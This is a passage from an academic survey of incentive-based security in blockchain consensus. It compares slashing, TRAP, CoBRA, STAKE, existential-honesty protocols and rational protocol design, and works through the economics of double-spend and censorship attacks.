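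With 34 colluding validators, a double-spend is possible if slow connections split the other 66 into two groups of 33. The colluders sign one block with the first group and a conflicting block with the second. Each block then has 67 signatures, and neither group knows about the other block.

But once both certificates are public, anyone can compare their lists of signers to see who cheated. A consensus protocol is accountable if, after any disagreement, all honest validators eventually obtain proof of cheating against at least a third of the validators. The blockchain can then slash the culprits' deposits.

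### The usual argument for slashing

*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) challenges the standard argument that slashing deters rational validators from double-spending. According to that argument, a validator who wants to double-spend has to find out whether enough others will join in. Without slashing, it could sign two conflicting blocks to see who follows, and it would lose nothing if nobody did. With slashing, signing both blocks costs it its deposit, so rational validators will not look for accomplices. The paper notes that Ethereum's documentation puts the cost of an attack at the amount staked times the price of the token.

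For this to work, the deposit has to exceed what the validator can gain by cheating, the evidence has to arrive before the validator withdraws the deposit, and someone has to enforce the penalty. None of these conditions is guaranteed. *CoBRA* points out that a large enough double-spend is worth the loss of a deposit, and that identifying the culprits does not compensate the people they cheated.

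### TRAP: rewarding conspirators who betray the others

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *TRAP*, propose rewarding conspirators who expose an attack before it succeeds. They call this a baiting strategy, because a rational validator can pretend to join a conspiracy in order to collect the reward. The protocol works as follows:

1. Every validator puts down a deposit. The validators then run an accountable consensus protocol, but treat its result as provisional.
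2. Each validator sends the others an encrypted message. It contains either a hash of the provisional result or proof that other validators have equivocated.
3. The validators exchange lists of the encrypted messages they have received, so nobody can add a late one unnoticed.
4. They release the keys. If enough messages contain the same result, it becomes final. If some contain proof of fraud, the validators settle on one result, reward one informer chosen at random and confiscate the deposits of the other conspirators, including the unlucky informers.

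Without the encryption, Byzantine conspirators could watch for an informer and immediately claim the reward themselves, and this threat might deter rational conspirators from informing. In TRAP, a conspirator has to commit to informing before it learns whether enough others have done so.

With *k* rational and *t* Byzantine validators out of *n*, the protocol works if

*n* > max(3*k*/2 + 3*t*, 2(*k* + *t*)).

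It is then (*k*, *t*)-robust, apart from the tiny chance that somebody breaks the cryptography. The original paper illustrates the condition with seven parties, two of them Byzantine and one rational. That example narrowly fails the condition, because 3/2 + 6 is 7.5, but eight parties would satisfy it.

With 100 validators, 10 of them Byzantine, the first part of the condition allows up to 46 rational validators and the second allows up to 39. Both parts must hold, so *k* can be at most 39, and the remaining 51 validators must be honest.

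In the worst case, all 49 others conspire and split the honest validators into groups of 26 and 25. The smaller group and the conspirators have 74 signatures, seven more than they need. Eight informers can therefore stop the attack by withholding their support.

The deposits must be large enough that a rational validator expects to gain more by informing on the conspiracy than by joining it. Suppose the double-spend would earn 1,000 coins in total. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that the Byzantine conspirators give their share away to recruit others, so each of the 39 rational ones gets about 25.6 coins. If every validator deposits 8 coins and the reward for informing is 33 times the deposit, an informer can win 264 coins. With eight informers, each has a one-in-eight chance of winning the reward and a seven-in-eight chance of losing 8 coins. The expected gain is 33 − 7 = 26 coins, slightly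 more than the 25.6 coins from the double-spend.

The conspirators' deposits pay for the reward, so a group of rational validators can't profit by staging an attack and exposing it themselves. A designer who doesn't know how many validators are Byzantine can use a larger deposit, slightly more than 1/33 of the total gain (about 30.3 coins here), which is enough for every combination the condition allows.

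The calculation covers only a conspirator who expects seven others to inform. A conspirator who expects nobody else to inform has much less reason to do so, since a single informer cannot stop the attack and earns the reward only if the attack fails. The numbers therefore also allow an outcome in which all the conspirators stay loyal because each expects the others to, although Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli describe informing as the dominant choice.

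They also prove that some kind of baiting is necessary. With 100 validators, a partially synchronous protocol can wait for at most 67 replies. A coalition of 34 or more can therefore always supply the missing replies to two separate groups, unless some of its members prefer to defect.

### Why one decision is easier than a ledger

TRAP's deposits work only if there is a limit to what the conspirators can gain. For a single decision, that limit is the value of the transactions being decided. But a ledger keeps growing, and a coalition can keep double-spending for as long as the network stays split. If the split lasts for ten blocks worth 1,000 coins each, each rational conspirator in the example gets about 256 coins, while informing still pays only 26.

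Larger deposits do not solve the problem, because partial synchrony sets no limit on how long the split may last. The conspirators do not need to be rich. *CoBRA* points out that the coins they have spent can return to them as rewards for participating, and they can then spend those coins again.

Naderi and Gramoli (2026) give a second reason in *STAKE*. Players in a repeated game observe earlier rounds and can adapt to them, so an equilibrium of one round need not be an equilibrium of the whole series. For example, a conspirator who would betray its partners in a single attack might stay loyal if they could exclude it from profitable attacks later.

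### CoBRA's impossibility results

*CoBRA* proves several limits on what blockchains with quorum certificates can achieve. The theorems assume that clients, the programs people use to access the blockchain, are silent. A silent client accepts a payment as soon as it receives a valid certificate, without consulting anyone else.

The first theorem concerns partially synchronous networks. If there are at least half as many Byzantine validators as honest ones, adding a rational validator makes security impossible. With 33 Byzantine validators, 66 honest ones and a single rational one, the proof goes roughly as follows:

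1. The adversary splits the honest validators into two groups of 33 and delays all messages between them.
2. The other 34 validators sign one block with the first group and a conflicting block with the second. Each group has to accept its block, because the other group might have crashed and the blockchain must keep running.
3. The 34 then withdraw their deposits. However long a withdrawal takes, the delay can last longer.
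4. When the two groups finally compare certificates, there is nothing left to slash.

The rational validator therefore shares in the double-spend at no risk. If the 100th validator had been honest, the blockchain would have been secure.

Suppose instead that 10 validators are Byzantine and 24 are rational. The Byzantine validators now need many rational partners, any of whom might inform on them. A second theorem shows that rewards for informers still cannot guarantee security if certificates need 67 signatures and there is no limit on how much money can be transferred. However large the deposit or reward, the conspirators can find a double-spend that pays more.

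Larger certificates can avoid this second result. If at most 10 validators are Byzantine, the blockchain can require 90 signatures, and any two certificates then share at least 80 signers. With up to 69 rational validators, at most 79 are not honest, so a double-spend would need an honest validator to sign both blocks. The summary of *CoBRA* puts the limit on rational and Byzantine validators at one third, but this applies to certificates of the usual size. Requiring 90 signatures also means that 11 absent validators can stop the blockchain. It therefore depends on the rational validators continuing to sign and on its designers being right that at most 10 validators are Byzantine.

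A known maximum delay makes the first attack detectable in time, but two problems remain. If rational and Byzantine validators together number 67, they can make any number of conflicting certificates, and a silent client cannot tell that no honest validator took part. A smaller coalition may still double-spend more than its deposits before the maximum delay has passed, so the blockchain must limit the value of the payments it finalises in that time.

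### How CoBRA makes forks unprofitable

CoBRA's own protocol follows from these limits. It assumes a known maximum delay and needs 34 honest validators out of 100. Up to 33 may be Byzantine, and the rest may be rational and collude with them.

Within any period as long as the maximum delay, each honest validator finalises payments totalling at most one validator's deposit. Payments beyond that must wait until the delay has passed and no conflicting block has appeared.

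In the worst case, 33 Byzantine and 33 rational validators isolate each of the 34 honest ones. The 66 colluders need only one more signature for a certificate, so they can create 34 conflicting blocks. Each honest validator accepts payments of up to *D*. One set of payments would have been legitimate, so the colluders double-spend 33*D*. Even if the Byzantine validators give their share to the rational ones, each rational validator gets only *D*, the same amount it loses when the evidence arrives. Withdrawals take more than twice the maximum delay, so none of them can remove a deposit in time.

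*CoBRA* assumes that a rational validator follows the protocol if it would only break even by deviating. The analysis also considers only gains inside the blockchain, so a validator that attacks because it has bet on a fall in the token's price counts as Byzantine. The analysis allows at most 33 Byzantine validators.

The limit of *D* would slow down a busy blockchain, so CoBRA lifts it when participation is high. If 85 validators have signed a chain's recent blocks, at least 19 of them must be honest, because only 66 validators are not. Those 19 are more than half of the 34 honest validators. No conflicting chain can also have signatures from more than half of the honest validators, so validators can finalise any amount on this chain immediately.

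This would usually be possible on Cosmos, an existing proof-of-stake network. In a sample of one million consecutive blocks, more than 99% had the required five-sixths participation. The longest run of blocks below that level was 147, or about 15 minutes. Cosmos handles about $180,000 of payments in an average 15 minutes, while the smallest deposit of an active validator was about $470,000, so even then the limit would seldom have delayed anyone. These figures describe normal operation, but a hostile minority could withhold its signatures to keep participation low, and large payments would then have to wait.

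A limit on value is also hard to apply beyond simple payments, because validators would need to know what a token or digital artwork is worth. *CoBRA* suggests that senders include an estimate, and that recipients who disagree with it wait for the full delay.

CoBRA meets a weaker standard than incentive compatibility. It ensures that no rational validator profits from creating conflicting final blocks or from permanently excluding a transaction, but a validator may still profit from delaying a transaction for a bribe. To keep such delays temporary, CoBRA pays fees only for periods in which at least 67 different validators have successfully proposed blocks. At least one of these must be honest, so an adversary cannot earn fees indefinitely while shutting out every honest proposer. Once the adversary has spent its money on bribes, the other validators go back to including transactions.

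If 34 to 66 validators are Byzantine, CoBRA can't prevent conflicting blocks, but it can refund the victims. The double-spend is still at most 33*D*, and the evidence proves at least 34 validators guilty, so their deposits cover the loss.

### STAKE: relying on the difficulty of splitting the network

STAKE also needs only 34 honest validators out of 100, but it does not need a known maximum delay. At most 33 validators may be Byzantine, and the other 33 may be rational. Naderi and Gramoli build on TRAP's method. Validators first reach a provisional decision and then exchange encrypted messages that may contain proof of fraud. Validators who supply proof share the confiscated deposits equally and sit out the next rounds of consensus, so they cannot immediately join another attack.

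If all 66 rational and Byzantine validators conspire, 17 of the 33 rational ones have to report the attack to ensure that every honest validator learns of it.

Two further assumptions limit what a conspiracy can expect to gain. First, each validator's deposit *s* has to be large enough relative to its liquidity *ℓ*, the money it can spend. Second, attempts to isolate part of the network succeed only with a low probability *p*. In the model, splitting the ledger in two takes two successful isolation attacks. If the Byzantine validators use their gains to bribe the rational ones, STAKE is secure when

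*s*/*ℓ* > *p*².

If *p* is 0.1, the deposit must exceed 1% of the validator's liquidity, so a validator with 1,000 coins to spend must deposit just over 10. If *p* is 0.001, a deposit of just over $1,000 is enough for $1 billion in liquidity. Naderi and Gramoli advertise $500, but this applies when the Byzantine validators do not pay bribes.

STAKE avoids *CoBRA*'s first impossibility theorem, which holds no matter how little money the validators have, by aiming for a weaker security guarantee. *CoBRA* requires a protocol to be secure in every possible case, including one in which the adversary splits the network for as long as it likes. STAKE only makes an attack unprofitable on average, which is enough if such splits are rare.

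The result is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. Naderi and Gramoli argue that *p* is low because successful double-spends are rare and computers can easily reconnect through other routes. But *p* may be far higher than history suggests for an attacker who controls important connections. At *p* = 0.5, the necessary deposit would be 25% of liquidity.

Someone also has to check how much money validators have. Naderi and Gramoli consider this realistic on regulated blockchains that verify users' identities. It would be harder on an open blockchain, where validators can keep money in accounts that nobody connects with them. In Naderi and Gramoli's own model, participants cannot tell whether several accounts belong to the same person.

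### Who carries out the penalty?

Slashing takes effect only when validators include the slashing transaction in a final block. Chung and Liu-Zhang examine what happens when the validators who would be slashed can keep that transaction out.

In this model, every validator is either honest or rational, and none knows which of the others are rational. The monopoly threshold is the smallest share of voting power with which a coalition can both finalise conflicting blocks and decide which transactions the blockchain records. If certificates need signatures from 67 of 100 validators, 67 colluding validators have this power.

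Rational validators can provably coordinate an attack without risking their deposits. If they are too few to reach the threshold for the attack, it does not go ahead and nobody loses anything. If they reach the threshold, the attack succeeds, and each rational validator gains ε and keeps its deposit. This is an ex post Nash equilibrium because no rational validator can do better by deviating, whichever of the others turn out to be rational.

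The theorem holds for any ε above zero, so a validator with a deposit of 32 coins would take part for a gain of 0.01 coins. Chung and Liu-Zhang show that a validator can find out whether others would join before it incriminates itself, which the usual argument assumes is impossible. They also show that a large enough coalition can then block its own punishment. They extend the result to blockchains that reward informers, so such rewards do not necessarily restore the deterrent.

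If no validator can reach the threshold alone, universal honesty is also an equilibrium, because a single validator gains nothing by deviating while the others stay honest. The theorem therefore does not imply that validators will attack. But honesty is fragile in this model, because validators lose nothing by finding out whether others are willing to attack.

The theorem also does not apply to a coalition that can create conflicting blocks only while the network is split. Such a coalition may be unable to stop the penalties afterwards. The model also assumes that the blockchain records the coalition's transactions in time for its members to withdraw their deposits.

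This analysis leaves out any fall in the token's price. If a coin costs $2,000, a deposit of 32 coins is worth $64,000, and a 10% fall would cost the validator $6,400. A gain of 0.01 coins would then be a poor reason to attack. Validators would need to expect a larger gain, or to sell their coins before the price fell.

The model also excludes enforcement from outside the protocol. After an attack, a blockchain's users could agree to continue from a version of the ledger without the attackers' deposits, or victims could go to court. Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that such measures may work and that slashing is still useful against careless operators, but they object to treating the total amount staked as the price of an attack.

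CoBRA avoids this problem because it assumes at least 34 honest validators. A certificate needs 67 signatures, so the other 66 validators cannot finalise their own withdrawals without an honest validator's signature.

### Safety without any honest validators

*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) assumes no honest validators. Of 100 validators, 33 are Byzantine and 67 are rational, and all of them may collude. *CoBRA* showed that silent clients cannot be safe in this situation, so here the clients have to communicate and wait.

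They communicate through full nodes, computers that store certificates and pass them on but do not vote or hold deposits. At least one full node must be honest, online since the beginning and reachable by every client, though nobody needs to know which one it is. Avarikioti and colleagues call this assumption existential honesty. The network must also have a known maximum delay, Δ.

When a client receives certificates for a new ledger, it relays them to the full nodes and waits for 2Δ. It confirms the ledger only if no conflicting one has arrived by then. If it has seen two conflicting ledgers, it confirms neither and "freezes".

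Suppose Δ is 10 seconds and Bob's client confirms a ledger at noon. It must have relayed the certificates at least 20 seconds earlier. The honest full node received them within 10 seconds and passed them on to the other clients, which took at most another 10 seconds. Every client that has been online therefore has them by noon. If Carol's client is about to confirm a conflicting ledger at noon or later, it detects the conflict and freezes instead. A client that has been offline first asks the full nodes for old certificates, and the same 20 seconds leave time for the request and the reply.

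The proof does not rely on incentives, so honest clients never confirm conflicting ledgers, even if all 100 validators are malicious. Each client must also check the transactions, because a certificate no longer guarantees that any honest validator has checked them.

The drawback is that clients can freeze, and the protocol cannot unfreeze them. An adversary needs two conflicting certificates to freeze a client. These have at least 34 signers in common, so at least one rational validator has to sign both and lose its deposit. It cannot recover the loss by double-spending, because no two clients will accept conflicting payments. The adversary therefore has to pay that validator nearly the full value of the deposit. If a deposit is 32 coins and the fees in a block never exceed 1 coin, an adversary with a budget of 31 coins or less cannot freeze anyone.

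That is modest protection for a blockchain with 3,200 coins at stake, although the adversary's own 33 validators may lose their deposits too. The budget also excludes fees the adversary saved from earlier blocks, which Avarikioti and colleagues acknowledge could pay for a freeze.

They assume that validators who equivocate lose their deposits. With no honest validators, a coalition might be able to keep the penalty off the ledger, as Chung and Liu-Zhang describe, and freezing clients could then be much cheaper. The safety result would still hold, since it doesn't depend on slashing.

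Clients also have to limit their time offline if the set of validators changes over time. Former validators who have withdrawn their deposits have nothing to lose by signing a false version of history. A client that stays offline for longer than deposits remain locked will still not confirm a conflicting ledger, but it may never be able to confirm the right one.

### What censorship remains

Safety does not ensure that a payment ever gets into the ledger. Rational validators may even exclude one another. Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, prove that if all validators are rational, joining a coalition that shuts out the rest and takes their rewards can be a subgame perfect equilibrium.

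Avarikioti and colleagues calculate how much an adversary can censor by bribing validators with its own fee income. In their protocol, the 67 signers of a block share its fees equally. If only the block's proposer received the fees, the other signers would have nothing to lose, and the adversary could hold up a block by paying one of them a tiny amount.

Suppose the adversary's 33 validators sign a block together with 34 rational ones, and the waiting transactions offer 67 coins in fees. If the block includes them all, each signer earns 1 coin. Now the adversary wants to leave out transactions that pay 32 of those coins:

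- The block pays 35 coins, and the adversary's 33 signers receive about 17.2 of them.
- Each rational signer earns about 0.48 coins less than before, which adds up to about 16.2 coins for all 34.
- The adversary can compensate them slightly more than fully and have nearly 1 coin left.

If it tried to leave out transactions worth 33 coins, it would earn about 16.7 coins and owe the same amount in compensation, leaving nothing to make the bribe attractive.

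In general, let *V* be the total fees on offer, *c* the fees of the censored transactions, and ρ the adversary's share of the signatures. The rational signers lose (1 − ρ)*c*, and the adversary earns ρ(*V* − *c*). It can pay for the censorship out of the same block's fees only if

(1 − ρ)*c* < ρ(*V* − *c*), or more simply *c* < ρ*V*.

With 33 of 67 signatures, ρ is about 49%, so the adversary can indefinitely keep transactions that carry just under half of the available fees out of every block. To censor more, it must pay one coin of its own for each additional coin of fees. The calculation assumes that all the rational signers know about the same transactions.

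Censoring below this limit reduces the adversary's income but doesn't require it to spend any savings, which is why Avarikioti and colleagues describe it as free. In the example, the adversary earns about 1 coin instead of the 33 it would have earned by including everything. An adversary that only wants money would not do this, but a Byzantine one might.

The result does not guarantee that a payment with an ordinary fee will ever get into a block if the adversary targets it. To be sure of getting into a block when the adversary spends only that block's fees, a transaction must offer at least 33/34 of the total fees offered by all the other waiting transactions. If the others offer 34 coins, it has to offer 33. An adversary with savings can exclude even such a transaction for a while, but eventually runs out of money.

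### Comparing the assumptions

The number of honest validators is a poor measure of how secure these designs are. Suppose 60 of 100 validators are honest, 30 are rational and 10 are Byzantine, and an outage splits the network for an hour. TRAP can still safely reach a single decision if its deposits match the possible gain. CoBRA requires far fewer honest validators, but it may fail if its designers assumed a maximum delay of ten minutes. STAKE allows for outages, but not for an adversary who can reliably cause them.

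| Result | Honest validators out of 100 | Network | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical consensus | At least 67 | Partially synchronous | None about motives |
| TRAP, by Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli | At least 51 | Partially synchronous | One decision, with a limit on the total gain; enough conspirators inform |
| *CoBRA* | At least 34 | Known maximum delay | Validators can value transactions; at most 33 are Byzantine |
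| STAKE, by Naderi and Gramoli | At least 34 | Partially synchronous, but isolation attacks rarely succeed | Deposits are large enough relative to liquidity; at most 33 validators are Byzantine |
| Attack by Chung and Liu-Zhang | Too few to stop the coalition | Any, if the blockchain records transactions in time | The coalition controls which penalties take effect; no fall in price and no outside enforcement |
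| Existential honesty, by Avarikioti and colleagues | None | Known maximum delay | One honest full node is always online; clients relay certificates and wait |

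## Can security be defined by what an attack earns?

Most of the consensus protocols just compared still rely on a limit on the number of Byzantine validators. In *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013), the attacker may instead corrupt, or take control of, any number of parties but has to pay for each one. A protocol is secure if no attack earns more than it costs.

### A game between a designer and an attacker

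The game has two players, a designer and an attacker. The designer moves first and publishes a protocol. The attacker studies it, then decides which parties to corrupt and how those parties will act. Everyone else follows the protocol. In the original version the game is zero-sum, so the designer loses whatever the attacker gains.

The participants are not players, because Garay and colleagues had in mind a group of people who trust one another and worry about an outsider. The model also covers participants who collude for profit, if the analyst treats them as a single attacker. Groce, Katz and colleagues had already studied consensus with one rational adversary in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*. They found that several classical results no longer hold in that setting, including the result that consensus is impossible when half or more of the parties are corrupt.

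### Calculating the attacker's payoff

The simulation proofs described earlier compare a protocol with an ideal version run by a trusted party. They rely on a simulator, an algorithm that achieves in the ideal version whatever the attacker achieves in the real protocol.

Garay and colleagues keep this method but give the trusted party deliberate weaknesses. For example, the simulator can make it leak private data or replace a correct result with a false one. Each of these breaches has a value to the attacker. The analyst scores an attack by the breaches the simulator needs to reproduce it. Because a simulator might use breaches it doesn't need, the score comes from the simulator that gives the attacker the least. The analyst also assumes the circumstances most favourable to the attacker, such as the best possible inputs.

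If a privacy breach is worth *v*, a false result is worth *w*, and corrupting each of *t* parties costs *c*, the attacker's expected payoff is

*v* · Pr(privacy breach) + *w* · Pr(false result) − *ct*.

A protocol is attack-payoff secure if an attacker can earn at most negligibly more against it than against an ideal version without its weaknesses. Attacking the ideal version gains nothing, so an attacker who has to pay for corruption does best to corrupt nobody.

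### An insecure protocol that nobody attacks

Suppose five companies want to calculate their average salary without revealing their own figures. They use a protocol that always gives the correct average and keeps the figures private as long as most of the companies are honest. Corrupting a company costs an attacker 10, and the private figures are worth 25 to the attacker.

| Companies corrupted | Cost | Value of what the attacker learns | Payoff |
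|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | −15 |

This protocol is insecure in the classical sense against an attacker who can corrupt three companies, but it is attack-payoff secure because she would lose at least 5 by attacking. If the figures were worth 35, she would gain 5 and the protocol would not be attack-payoff secure either. Garay and colleagues prove that an attack-payoff secure protocol exists for any computation if a privacy breach is worth less than it costs to corrupt a majority and the attacker chooses her victims at the start.

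The example also depends on the companies being separate targets. If all five use the same vulnerable program, the attacker might corrupt them all for 10. The general model allows for this, since the analyst can assign a separate cost to each group of parties.

When corrupting a party costs little compared with the value of a breach, some computations have no attack-payoff secure protocol. The designer can then look for the protocol that minimizes what the best attack earns. Suppose Alice and Bob are computing a result together. Corrupting one of them costs the attacker 10, a privacy breach is worth 40 and a false result is worth 30. Their protocol splits the result into two shares that are useless separately, then picks at random who receives the missing share first. If the attacker controls Bob and Bob is first, he can take the result and leave Alice without it. The simulator can reproduce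 this attack with either kind of breach, so the attack is valued at the lower amount, 30. If Alice is first, Bob gets the result too late to cheat her. Each order is equally likely, so the attacker earns at most 30/2 − 10 = 5 on average. For some computations, no protocol reduces this further.

Most of these results require only limits on what the attacker stands to gain, not exact amounts.

### Bitcoin without an honest majority

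*But Why Does It Work?* (Badertscher, Garay and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to Bitcoin. Mining pools could together control most of the computing power, yet nobody had observed them colluding to break the system. The paper examines whether the miners' own interests could explain this.

In this model, the attacker earns the block rewards of the miners she controls and pays for their computing. She earns nothing just for creating a fork, meaning two competing versions of the blockchain. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the designer wants honest miners to make money and the blockchain to stay free of forks.

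With a constant reward per block and no transaction fees, the attacker does best by mining as the protocol prescribes, however much of the computing power she controls, except that she has her blocks delivered before everyone else's. Badertscher and colleagues call this strong attack-payoff security. The result assumes that puzzle difficulty never changes, which removes the main reward for selfish mining.

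Honest miners must also earn enough to keep mining. Suppose one attempt at the puzzle costs one cent and has a one-in-a-million chance of success, so a block costs $10,000 on average. If the reward is worth less than that, honest miners would be better off stopping. The protocol is then not incentive compatible, because incentive compatibility here requires that both the attacker and the honest miners as a group prefer to follow the protocol.

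The conditions that Badertscher and colleagues prove sufficient for incentive compatibility are much stricter. If *R* is the value of the reward, *m* the cost of an attempt, *p* its chance of success and *n* the number of equally powerful miners, they require

*R* > *nm*/*p* and *R* > *m*/[*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹].

With 1,000 miners in the example, the reward would have to exceed $10 million. Competition would be unlikely to leave miners such a large margin, so Bitcoin probably falls between the two results, a case the paper does not resolve. Even under these conditions, the comparison covers only alternatives that produce valid Bitcoin blocks.

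### Why uneven fees cause trouble

Transaction fees make some blocks more valuable than others. Badertscher and colleagues assume a maximum total of reward and fees per block. If every miner always has enough well-paying transactions to reach that maximum, all blocks are again worth the same. Bitcoin then remains strongly attack-payoff secure even if the block reward falls to zero, as it eventually will.

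This no longer holds when few transactions pay high fees. Suppose there is no block reward, one transaction pays 5 BTC and the others pay almost nothing. If only one miner knows about the 5 BTC transaction, that miner will not pass it on. If an honest miner has put it in a block, a coalition with most of the computing power can replace that block and take the 5 BTC, which earns the coalition more than adding a new block with almost no fees.

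Users therefore contribute to security by offering high fees. When they do not, security depends on an honest majority. Badertscher and colleagues suggest fixing the total fees that each block may collect, so that any surplus goes to later blocks.

Their model treats miners and users as different people, so it leaves out a stronger motive for forking, which is that a miner can gain by reversing her own payment.

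### Explaining majority attacks

In practice, attackers have double-spent on several smaller cryptocurrencies, often with rented computing power. They hit Ethereum Classic three times in August 2020. *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, by Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, therefore adds a payment for creating a fork to the attacker's utility.

The researchers were surprised that the model still predicted no attacks as long as mining was profitable. If honest mining earns $100 an hour, an attacker can earn as much as she would from a $1 million double-spend by mining honestly for 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The definition of security allowed this comparison because it set no fixed limit on how long she could mine. Adding the cost of mining equipment did not change the result.

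The solution was to let the value of block rewards decline until mining no longer covers its costs. This represents an attacker who plans to stay for a limited time or cares less about distant income. Honest mining then has a maximum profit *H*. If *F* is the gain from double-spending, *M* the net mining income during the attack and *E* the cost of equipment, attacking is better when

*F* > *H* − *M* + *E*.

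If honest mining would earn $20,000 in total, mining during the attack earns $5,000, and the equipment costs $300,000, the double-spend has to bring in more than $315,000 to be worthwhile. An attacker who rents doesn't have to buy equipment, and the rent may make honest mining unprofitable, so that *H* is zero. If she then loses $60,000 on mining during the attack, any double-spend above $60,000 is worthwhile.

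Calculations with Ethereum Classic's figures from February 2021 show the same contrast. An attacker with a one-week horizon would not profit from buying machines at $3,000 each, even with a double-spend, but would profit from renting cheaply. Over 40 weeks, buying was far more profitable. The model's results are consistent with the attacks on Ethereum Classic, but Badertscher, Lu and Zikas chose its utility with such attacks in mind, so this is weak evidence that it could predict new ones.

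### How more confirmations change the payoff

A seller can wait for more blocks, called confirmations, before handing over the goods. The attacker then has to replace a longer stretch of the blockchain, which takes longer and costs more, while the amount she can steal stays the same.

Suppose an attacker can double-spend $500,000, and keeping a majority of the computing power costs her $20,000 an hour after mining income. Any attack that takes more than 25 hours loses money. At ten minutes per block, 25 hours is 150 blocks, so a seller who waits for well over that number should be safe.

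Badertscher, Lu and Zikas prove a general version that covers every strategy. From the attacker's utility, they derive how far and how long she could afford to exceed the computing power that Bitcoin normally tolerates. They then use an earlier result about how blockchains recover from such periods to limit how many blocks she could undo. If sellers wait for more blocks than that, the protocol is attack-payoff secure. Sellers cannot take a waiting time directly from the theorem, because it gives part of the limit only up to a constant factor.

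Waiting for more confirmations deters the attacker only if a longer attack eventually loses money. As long as the block rewards she collects on her own branch cover her costs, extra confirmations don't make the attack more expensive.

### Attackers with less than half the computing power

Georghiades, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Majority is Not Required*, analyse an attacker who is likely to fail. She pays for something and secretly mines a branch without the payment. The seller delivers after *k* confirmations, and she succeeds if she finds *k* + 1 blocks before the other miners do. Her expected profit is

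*P* · [(*k* + 1)*b* + *T* + *f*] − *C*,

where *P* is her chance of success, *b* the block reward, *T* the amount she double-spends, *f* the fees and *C* the expected cost of mining.

In one week of April 2023, the average Bitcoin block transferred about 775 BTC and paid its miner 6.25 BTC plus 0.16 in fees. Georghiades and colleagues assume that mining a block costs as much as it pays, that sellers wait for six confirmations, and that the attacker can double-spend everything in a block. Their formula then gives these results:

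| Attacker's share of computing power | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4% | 19.9 BTC | 20.8 BTC | −0.9 BTC |
| 26% | 3.0% | 24.5 BTC | 21.6 BTC | 2.9 BTC |

The threshold is therefore just above a quarter. At 26%, however, the attacker would need about 33 attempts per success, and each time she would have to buy something worth 775 BTC and presumably resell it. She would lose her profit if reselling cost more than about 0.4% of the price. Georghiades and colleagues also acknowledge that double-spending an entire block is a worst case.

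Waiting for 20 confirmations instead of 6 reduces the chance of success at 26% to about 0.05%, and by the same formula the attacker would have to double-spend about 140,000 BTC to break even.

Georghiades and colleagues propose that miners, rather than sellers, provide this protection by limiting the value of the payments in each block so that an attack is unprofitable. Miners have a reason to do this because a successful attack wipes out their rewards. In a simulation with an attacker who had 45% of the computing power, miners who ignored the danger lost money. Alternatively, fees of 1.25% to 1.5% of the amount transferred would attract enough mining to protect April 2023's payments against an attacker with 30% of the computing power, but these fees are at least 60 times what users were paying.

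This attacker mines only while attacking and cannot give up early or continue once the other miners have won the race. *When Should Selfish Miners Double-Spend?* (2025) examines an attacker who combines double-spending with a form of selfish mining. If that strategy already earns her at least as large a share of the rewards as honest mining, she can attempt double-spends at no extra cost. If this is true however long she holds out, no number of confirmations is safe.

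### One attacker or many?

Rational Protocol Design models all corrupt participants as a single attacker, so it suits a mining pool under one manager or a criminal who has hijacked many computers. It can exaggerate the danger from separate conspirators, who might betray one another. TRAP, for instance, rewards validators who inform on their co-conspirators, but these rewards have no effect on an attacker who owns all the conspiring validators.

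The model can also underestimate the danger. Newman (2023) argues in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that many small miners are cheaper to corrupt than a few large ones. Suppose an attack would make $100 million of mining equipment worthless. A single owner would want more than $100 million to take part. If 1,000 miners own equal shares, each loses $100,000 when the attack succeeds, whether or not they joined. If one miner's participation raises the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, that miner loses $100 on average by joining, so an attacker might recruit all 1,000 for little more than $100,000.

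Rational Protocol Design can include this lower price, but the analyst must first derive it from a game between the miners. In *Incentivizing Double-Spend Collusion in Bitcoin*, Liao and Katz describe how a minority attacker could recruit miners by offering unusually large fees to those who extend her branch.

The models also differ in how they treat luck. If Kiayias and Stouka included double-spending in their utility, a 2.4% chance of gaining 775 BTC would count against Bitcoin under their test, even though the attempt would lose money on average.

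Victims may also respond to an attack. In *Majority is Not Required*, the seller waits for confirmations and then accepts the outcome. In *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, the victim can use the attacker's method to restore the original payment. Each side can keep spending to outlast the other, and this threat produces a subgame perfect equilibrium in which nobody attacks. A large exchange might be able to make that threat, but a shop that cannot afford to rent most of a network's computing power could not.

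## Can these analyses be automated and combined?

A program called CheckMate can check a game tree for weak immunity, practicality and collusion resilience. It has analysed a model of Lightning whose game tree has more than 100 million nodes. Combining results about separate protocols is harder, because one protocol can change what people gain from deviating from another.

### Why hand proofs do not scale

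The number of strategy profiles in a game tree is the product of the numbers of actions at its branching points. If Alice has three ways to close a channel, and Bob has two possible responses to each of two of them, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 profiles. The closing game that Rain and colleagues drew by hand has about 16 trillion profiles, according to *CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023).

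With backward induction, the analyst does not have to go through the profiles one by one, but still has to know which utility is larger at each branching point. When the utilities contain symbols instead of numbers, the answer may depend on their values, as when Bob's best response to an old split depends on the revocation fee *f*. Each undecided comparison can double the number of cases, so ten independent comparisons produce 1,024.

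### How CheckMate works

The analyst gives CheckMate a game tree, one or more honest histories and any constraints on the symbols, such as *f* > 0. CheckMate stores each utility as a pair, with money first and infinitesimal quantities second, so −*d* + α becomes (−*d*, α).

For each honest history and each property, CheckMate writes a formula with three requirements:

- The players choose exactly one action at every branching point.
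- Their choices produce the honest history.
- The property holds for all permitted values of the symbols.

It passes the formula to Z3, a solver that looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetical conditions. The formula has a true-or-false variable for each action in the game. If Z3 finds suitable values for these variables, they describe a strategy profile that proves the property.

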